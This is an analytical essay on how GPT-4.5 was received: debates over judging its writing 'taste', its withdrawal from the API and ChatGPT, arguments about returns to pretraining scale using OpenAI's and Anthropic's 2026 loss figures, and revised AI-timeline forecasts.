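Some admirers blamed the voters. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster, wrote that ranking models by their writing requires recognising good writing, which many people can't do. Another user, Nabeel Qureshi, found the difference between the two poems "so stark and obvious", and recalled studies in which readers had preferred GPT-4's poems to those of great poets. Mowshowitz partly agreed, writing that "people have no taste, but then maybe neither do I". The voters may well have been poor judges, but admirers could use the same explanation to dismiss any poll GPT-4.5 lost.

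Interconnects had a more interesting explanation for the poll results. The polls used a recent version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had probably distilled from GPT-4.5 by training the smaller model on the larger one's output. GPT-4o's smaller size also made it quicker to refine through post-training. If that is right, GPT-4o users were already getting part of what made GPT-4.5 special at a small fraction of the price.

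### The trouble with measuring taste

After his tests, Karpathy said there was "an evaluation crisis". He thought the older benchmarks were worn out or too narrow. Developers had also begun to tailor their models to Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between the answers of two anonymous models. He had turned to informal impressions instead, but now feared they were misleading too.

Mowshowitz largely agreed. Models soon reach the top of any fixed benchmark and develop new abilities that it was never built to measure. Informal impressions rest on a few examples and on trust in whoever reports them, and he cited the physicist Richard Feynman's warning that the easiest person to fool is yourself. Appealing to taste is also risky, because the word can come to mean only whatever people with taste prefer. He still believed that "a real thing" was closely correlated with it.

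Mowshowitz could roughly imagine a test of GPT-4.5's particular strengths, but he did not know how to stop developers from gaming it once they learned how it worked. He recommended combining all the available evidence and looking closely at the details, especially behaviour that earlier models had not shown. His own reviews generally follow this method, which leaves readers dependent on his judgment.

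Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, was more hopeful. He argued that critical thinking and coming up with ideas are important uses of AI, that GPT-4.5 was good at both, and that both are "actually measurable". He thought OpenAI had hurt itself by publishing only the usual coding and exam scores. Taste could be tested in a similar way, by having experienced editors rank pairs of answers without knowing their source. If the editors mostly agreed with one another and kept choosing GPT-4.5, the quality would be real even though the public had missed it. If they disagreed, "taste" would be mostly personal preference.

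The top comment under the LessWrong copy of the review was much more sceptical. The commenter recalled that after the releases of GPT-3 and GPT-4, people quickly found tasks that the new model could do and the old one could not. With GPT-4 these were often odd puzzles that a casual user would never try, but anyone who looked could find them, and nobody needed taste to see the difference. The commenter thought a stranger shown Karpathy's pairs would mostly notice how alike they were, with the same unfunny jokes and clumsy verse, and concluded that people who talked about taste were accidentally admitting that the improvement was small.

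Karpathy remembered the earlier jump differently. In remarks Willison quoted, he described a hackathon two years before where he and others looked for prompts on which GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5. Clear examples "definitely existed" but were hard to find. He felt the same about GPT-4.5, finding everything slightly better in ways that were hard to point to. Another commenter on LessWrong replied that GPT-4o was far better than the original GPT-4, and that GPT-4.5's improvement on the 2023 model would not be subtle. That may be true, but customers in February 2025 were choosing between GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, so the sceptic's comparison was the relevant one for them.

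The sceptic's argument is weakest on factual knowledge, because no one needs good taste to appreciate a rise of 24 percentage points on SimpleQA. But the commenter also found embarrassing factual mistakes, including a description of Yudkowsky, who is American, as an Israeli blogger and activist.

Some later evidence supports the admirers. The *'GPT-4.5' directory* on Gwern's website lists *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), by Jones and Bergen, as research on the model. In a Turing test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person through text conversations. Passing fits Altman's remark about talking to a thoughtful person, but it is poor evidence of good writing, since a model can pass by being as casual and careless as people usually are online. The directory also lists a post about GPT-4.5's "shockingly impressive" ability to work out where a photograph was taken. This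 is closer to the concrete example the sceptic wanted, but it would count only if GPT-4o failed on the same photographs.

Altman's remarks at a meeting with developers in January 2026 are better evidence. Someone raised complaints that the new GPT-5.2 wrote prose that was "unwieldy" and "hard to read" compared with GPT-4.5's. "I think we just screwed that up," Altman answered, according to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*. He explained that OpenAI had put coding and reasoning first, and hoped that later versions would be "much better at writing than 4.5 was". His remarks aren't a measurement either, but he accepted GPT-4.5 as the standard GPT-5.2 had failed to meet, even though he had commercial reasons to defend the newer model.

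### The withdrawal

OpenAI warned at launch that it might not keep GPT-4.5 in the API, which developers use to connect their own software to its models. Serving such a large model used computing capacity that the company also needed to build new models. Altman soon reported that people were emailing "with such passion" to ask OpenAI never to stop offering it. Mowshowitz wrote that it would be "a tragedy" if OpenAI pulled the model without replacing it with one that did similar things. He thought the obvious solution was to charge more, and supposed that OpenAI wanted to avoid criticism for doing so. He also discounted the emails a little, because a threat to take away something cool always brings out fans trying to save it.

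On 14 April 2025 OpenAI told developers that API access to GPT-4.5 would end on 14 July. It recommended GPT-4.1, a new and much cheaper model that scored about 55% on SWE-Bench Verified, compared with 38% for GPT-4.5. Many users soon protested in a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT-4.5-preview model will be removed from the API* (2025). One, who relied on GPT-4.5 to mark young people's physics and mathematics answers accurately but encouragingly, compared the decision to Fender taking away a classic guitar because a new one had done better on benchmarks. Another reported that GPT-4.1 beat GPT-4o in private tests but fell far short of GPT-4.5.

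Several of them offered to pay more. People who post in such a thread are not typical customers, and some may have used the model for free, since one mentioned that OpenAI had been giving away up to $75 worth of tokens a day in return for data. Still, they had used the model in their work for weeks or months, so they are better judges of its value than people who posted on launch day.

In his review of GPT-4.1 that April, Mowshowitz wrote that he had been very sad when he thought OpenAI was removing GPT-4.5 altogether, but considered the decision reasonable once he learned that the model would stay in ChatGPT. He argued that it was too expensive to offer widely through the API while chips were scarce, except perhaps to rivals who wanted to distill its output, and that OpenAI had no reason to help them. This fits his argument about price, which concerned people reading the output, most of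 whom could use ChatGPT. It fits less well with his plea to let customers pay, because the forum users were asking to do that, and a higher price would have reduced the demand for chips. The danger of distillation is a better reason to remove the model from the API, since a competitor might think the output worth almost any price.

GPT-4.5 remained in ChatGPT for nearly another year. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI announced in its *Model Release Notes* that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 27 June, exactly sixteen months after the launch, citing limited usage. By then only paying users could select GPT-4.5, and only after changing a setting, which must have kept usage down.

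By Mowshowitz's standard, the loss depends on whether OpenAI had a replacement ready. By Altman's own account, it did not have one in January. On the day it announced the retirement, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant, a newer model for everyday chat, to make its replies easier to read, more natural in conversation and less reliant on bullet points. Those changes address the sort of complaint users had made about GPT-5.2, but the notes contain no comparison with GPT-4.5's writing.

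## What the model showed about the returns to scale

GPT-4.5 was so expensive because it was so large, and reviewers disagreed about what the extra size had achieved. Mowshowitz found most of the results disappointing. Other readers concluded from the same scores that making models larger no longer brought worthwhile gains, that the old trend was continuing, or that OpenAI had misallocated its computing budget. In November 2026 OpenAI published measurements of its pretrained models, including GPT-4.5, that settle part of the argument.

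### Log-linear returns

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Its returns are log-linear if each tenfold increase buys roughly the same step in performance:

score ≈ *a* + *b* × log₁₀(training compute)

Here *b* is the number of points gained per tenfold increase in compute. If *b* is 10, a model that scores 40% needs ten times the compute to reach 50% and a hundred times to reach 60%. The line stays straight as long as the developer keeps multiplying its compute, but each step takes ten times as much as the one before. An optimist and a pessimist can agree on the line and disagree only about whether the next step is worth the money.

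A test score can't keep rising with compute forever, because it stops at 100%. Researchers find a steadier relationship between compute and loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text. Scaling laws mostly describe loss, and it is much harder to predict which abilities will appear as loss falls. According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, the team that pretrained the model relied more on loss and a closely related measure, perplexity, than on task benchmarks. The team thought of pretraining as compression. A model that predicts unseen text well must have learned some structure from its training data, so even a small improvement in loss might change its behaviour a lot.

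Reviewers in February 2025 had no loss figures for GPT-4.5, and OpenAI had not disclosed the model's training compute. Commenters on LessWrong assumed it was about ten times that of the original GPT-4. Everyone outside the company had to judge the returns to scale from benchmarks and impressions.

### What Mowshowitz concluded

Mowshowitz thought the model's "clearly disappointing" results outside aesthetics "should inform our expectations". He did not say which expectations, or how much they should change. He probably meant that people should expect less from making models bigger, at least in mathematics, science and code.

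He qualified this in two ways. First, he thought pretraining and reasoning bring "largely distinct benefits, at least under current implementations". If so, comparing GPT-4.5 with o1 on competition mathematics tests pretraining on what reasoning does best. Second, he thought OpenAI might not have done a very good job. To him, OpenAI seemed to have got more for its money than xAI had with Grok 3, and in new ways, but GPT-4.5 was slow and expensive to run. We can't tell from one disappointing model whether the method is weak or the developer applied it badly.

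The model's age also makes the returns to scale harder to judge. Mowshowitz asked whether OpenAI had spent this much compute "too early", given the speculation that GPT-4.5 had finished training in summer 2024. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, a preview of o1, in September 2024, so a model finished that summer would have been planned and trained before the company had a reasoning product to compare it with. By February 2025, it would have been competing with models that incorporated half a year of newer research.

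Mowshowitz suspected that Anthropic had earlier decided not to serve a large model, Claude Opus 3.5, for similar reasons. Andrew Conner, one of the users he quotes, guessed that Anthropic had kept that model to help build others, while OpenAI released its own at a very high price because of pressure from competitors. If so, GPT-4.5 was unusual mainly because it was released to the public.

The hardware of the time also supports the idea that the model came early. A developer can train a model long before it can afford to run it for millions of people. A commenter on LessWrong later argued that models with several trillion parameters became practical to serve only in late 2025, and then only for Google DeepMind and Anthropic, because such models need groups of closely linked chips with a lot of shared memory. The commenter said OpenAI would not have enough of these chips until later in 2026.

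### Whether the trend had broken

Marcus treated the release as vindication. "Scaling data and compute is not a physical law," he wrote, adding that the results were not what OpenAI had hoped for. David Manheim, a researcher on AI risk, made the narrower claim that GPT-4.5 further discredited the idea that straight lines on publicised metrics are a useful measure of progress. That objection would stand even if the lines continued. Manheim also saw a strong case that OpenAI had already lost its key talent to competitors.

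Jaime Sevilla, the director of the research group Epoch AI, thought the scaling trends had continued with GPT-4.5. Across earlier models, he wrote, ten times the training compute had come with about 10 more points on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and 20 more on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. GPT-4.5 scored about 20 points higher than GPT-4o on GPQA and AIME, and he was puzzled that people were "just not impressed".

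OpenAI's published scores make it possible to check this. GPT-4o scored 53.6% on GPQA and GPT-4.5 scored 71.4%, a gain of 17.8 points. By Sevilla's rule, that gain should take 10^1.78, or about 60 times as much compute, and nobody was suggesting the gap was that large. With ten times the compute, the rule predicts a score of 63.6%, nearly 8 points below GPT-4.5's. If GPT-4.5 used only three or four times as much compute, as one LessWrong commenter thought, the predicted gain is 5 or 6 points, about a third of the actual gain.

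GPT-4.5 beat the trend on this test, but it is less clear that its size was responsible. OpenAI had trained it partly on data derived from smaller models, and if any of those were reasoning models, some of the improvement in science and mathematics may have come indirectly from their reasoning. A user called Coagulopath similarly guessed that whatever "magic" people detected in the writing was due to reinforcement learning, not scale. Sevilla's comparison is good evidence against a collapse in returns, but it doesn't separate the effect of pretraining from the effects of everything else OpenAI changed.

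The LessWrong commenter who gave the three- or fourfold estimate was trying to explain why such a gain felt small. The commenter thought people were confusing GPT-4o with GPT-4, when GPT-4o was more like a "GPT-4.25". Nvidia's H100 does about three times as much arithmetic as its predecessor, the A100, so the commenter argued that developers could plausibly have trained some recent models with four or five times the compute of the original GPT-4. GPT-4.5 might then have used only three or four times as much compute as those models. The two steps multiply to between 12 and 20 times GPT-4's compute, slightly more than the usual estimate.

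Before ChatGPT, the public knew of very few models at each scale, and every new one looked like a leap. By 2025 developers had filled the gaps with intermediate models. The commenter compared this to the sorites paradox, in which no single grain of sand turns a collection into a heap. Small steps between neighbouring models can add up to a large difference between the first and the last.

Another commenter replied, "Hard disagree, this is evidence of slowdown." This person wrote that a large jump from the original GPT-4 would still be noticeable, and that they saw none. Someone else pointed out that a few enthusiasts still preferred the oldest version of GPT-4, which OpenAI was selling at nearly GPT-4.5's price. OpenAI had since tuned its smaller models for speed, cost and benchmarks, so the old version would be a fairer comparison on matters of taste.

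The objection rests on weak evidence, one person's memory of a two-year-old model. But the sorites argument also has an uncomfortable implication. The sceptic who had dismissed the talk of taste noted that clear wins are hard to find between two models that differ twofold in compute, and that somebody might now say "10x is the new 2x". If that is true, the budget will have to be multiplied by more each time for customers to notice an improvement, even while the benchmark line stays straight.

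### Whether reasoning was the better buy

Bob McGrew, formerly of OpenAI, thought pretraining still worked but was the wrong use of compute in 2025, because o1 was better than GPT-4.5 on most problems. He saw a lot of "low-hanging fruit" left in reasoning, and said pretraining was "just waiting for reasoning to catch up to log-linear returns".

To illustrate his point with invented numbers, suppose a developer uses 100 units of compute on pretraining and 1 unit on reasoning. A tenfold increase in reasoning takes 9 more units, compared with 900 for pretraining. Even if both increases bring the same improvement, the one in reasoning takes a hundredth as much additional compute. This advantage disappears once the developer uses as much compute on reasoning as on pretraining, because the next tenfold increase then takes the same amount for either. A contributor to LessWrong, looking back on 2025,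 estimated that post-training had been about thirty times as efficient as pretraining at the margin, and expected the advantage to reverse soon if reinforcement learning scaled even worse.

Mowshowitz answered McGrew with "Perhaps", followed by his remark about distinct benefits. Later evidence supports both of them. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o with o3, the larger reasoning model behind deep research. Their pretraining losses were roughly equal, so the comparison comes close to controlling for the quality of the pretrained model. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. This shows how much OpenAI could gain without a bigger pretrained model.

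Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* places a general speed-up at around the time reasoning models arrived. The analysis can't isolate the cause, because within the same few months developers used more reinforcement learning, had their models write out their reasoning, and spent more compute on each answer. The one exception among its four measures was the programming benchmark WeirdML V2, where a single straight line fitted the whole period best. That benchmark gives models only five attempts at working code and no external tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on.

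Mowshowitz reported that GPT-4.5 took first place on the WeirdML benchmark when it came out, and that its programs were much shorter than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and ran faster. A model without reasoning therefore led on a test where the arrival of reasoning did not visibly speed up later progress. One would expect this if pretraining and reasoning training bring different benefits, though one benchmark is narrow evidence, and newer models soon followed GPT-4.5.

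### OpenAI's loss figures

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki published the record of loss that reviewers had lacked. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most techniques in modern AI are ways of "harnessing" intelligence that comes from a simpler process, training a model to predict or compress a very large body of data. Pachocki wanted developers to compare their models by perplexity and to base shared safety standards on it.

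Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate the figure on OpenAI's chart, which is log-perplexity, another name for the loss. The tester gives the model some text, looks up the probability *p* it assigned to each token that actually came next, and averages the negative logarithms over all *N* tokens:

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*

A model that gives the right token a probability of 25% scores 1.39 on that token. At 50% it scores 0.69, and at 100% it scores zero, so lower is better. OpenAI measured this score on a fixed set of text from its own codebase, which it had kept out of training.

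In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) noted that GPT-4.5 had about the same perplexity as GPT-5.5, a much newer model, which changes the 2025 assessment of GPT-4.5. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differed very little. He concluded that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 had come almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning, "except for GPT-4.5 being larger". Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

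This makes it less likely that OpenAI botched the pretraining of GPT-4.5, as he suggested in 2025 it may have. A botched model would hardly have matched the base of a 2026 flagship. The problem was more likely that GPT-4.5 had no reasoning and was too big to serve cheaply. GPT-5.5's much lower price suggests that OpenAI later found a cheaper way to offer a pretrained model of similar strength.

The figures also help in assessing Marcus's claim. OpenAI's pretraining nearly stood still for three years, probably because OpenAI seldom scaled up. The lack of progress would also fit the view that scaling had failed, but the one much larger model released in that period did improve. Manheim's complaint about metrics looks more convincing than it did, because anyone who followed only the loss from GPT-4o to o3 would have missed one of the biggest advances of the period.

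Two days after OpenAI published the new data, METR analysed them in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), which fitted two straight lines to the models' scores by release date. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The typical probability that OpenAI's best model assigned to the right next token therefore used to grow by about 2% a year, in relative terms, and now grows by about 17%. At the new rate, OpenAI lowers log-perplexity as much in about half a year as it did between GPT-3.5 and early 2026.

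The user gw (2026) objected in *gw's Shortform* that METR had left out the obvious explanation. gw called it common knowledge that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, had described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw argued that once OpenAI fixed its problems, it could apply the accumulated research and use a larger stock of chips. gw did not claim to know that this was right, but considered it the default hypothesis.

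GPT-4.5 fits gw's account if the model is as old as Mowshowitz suspected. It would then have been finished near the start of the two lean years but appeared late on the chart, which plots models by release date. Catching up would also produce a burst of progress that slows once the backlog is gone, so METR's steep line is a poor guide to the next few years unless it has another cause.

Two weaknesses in the data affect these conclusions. Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve was an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubted it but thought it possible, since OpenAI admitted that the test set was small. He also mentioned a concern that the figures might not correct for the new tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. It tends to produce fewer, longer tokens, which are harder to guess. Without a correction, GPT-4o and its successors would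 look worse against GPT-4 than they were, and the flat part of the curve would hide some progress. The match between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 is more reliable, as long as both used the newer tokenizer.

The second weakness is that OpenAI plotted loss against dates, while Raschka wanted to see it against training FLOP. The chart is good evidence that pretraining has not reached a plateau, which was his main point. But without knowing each model's training compute, nobody can tell how much improvement a tenfold increase produced, or whether GPT-4.5 lay above or below the line that OpenAI expected.

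Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to publish its own figures, and the company did so on 4 December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) shows that loss fell over time at Anthropic too. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but stressed that loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

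### Forecasts after GPT-4.5

In 2025, the forecaster Eli Lifland wrote that if his first impression of GPT-4.5 held up, he was lengthening his timelines, his estimates of how long it will take to build AI that can do the most important human work. He thought the model was not much better than GPT-4o, especially at coding, for at least fifteen times the price. Another forecaster, Daniel Kokotajlo, also lengthened his timelines slightly that year, moving his median to 2028. His main reason was an argument from benchmarks and the gaps between them and real work, but he had "no doubt" that an apparent slowdown in pretraining had influenced him.

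They have since reversed direction and shortened their forecasts. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. An AI counts as an automated coder if a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Kokotajlo and Lifland now thought that the time horizon METR measures for AI models was doubling about every four months, down from their earlier estimate of five and a half. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the forecasts a little more in August.

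The November revision was much bigger. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed AI development. They define this as the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group changed its forecast after METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

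These forecasts are for different milestones, so their dates aren't directly comparable, and none of those dates has arrived, but the reasons behind the forecasts are informative. Lifland and Kokotajlo were right in 2025 that OpenAI's pretraining had slowed. They inferred from this that advanced AI was further away, but that inference looks weaker because coding agents then improved faster than they expected while OpenAI's pretraining loss was still almost flat.

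In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) later considered what would happen if companies stopped training models with lower perplexity. They find it plausible that existing pretrained models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher fairly efficiently, but say it is unclear how much further post-training can go without better pretrained models.
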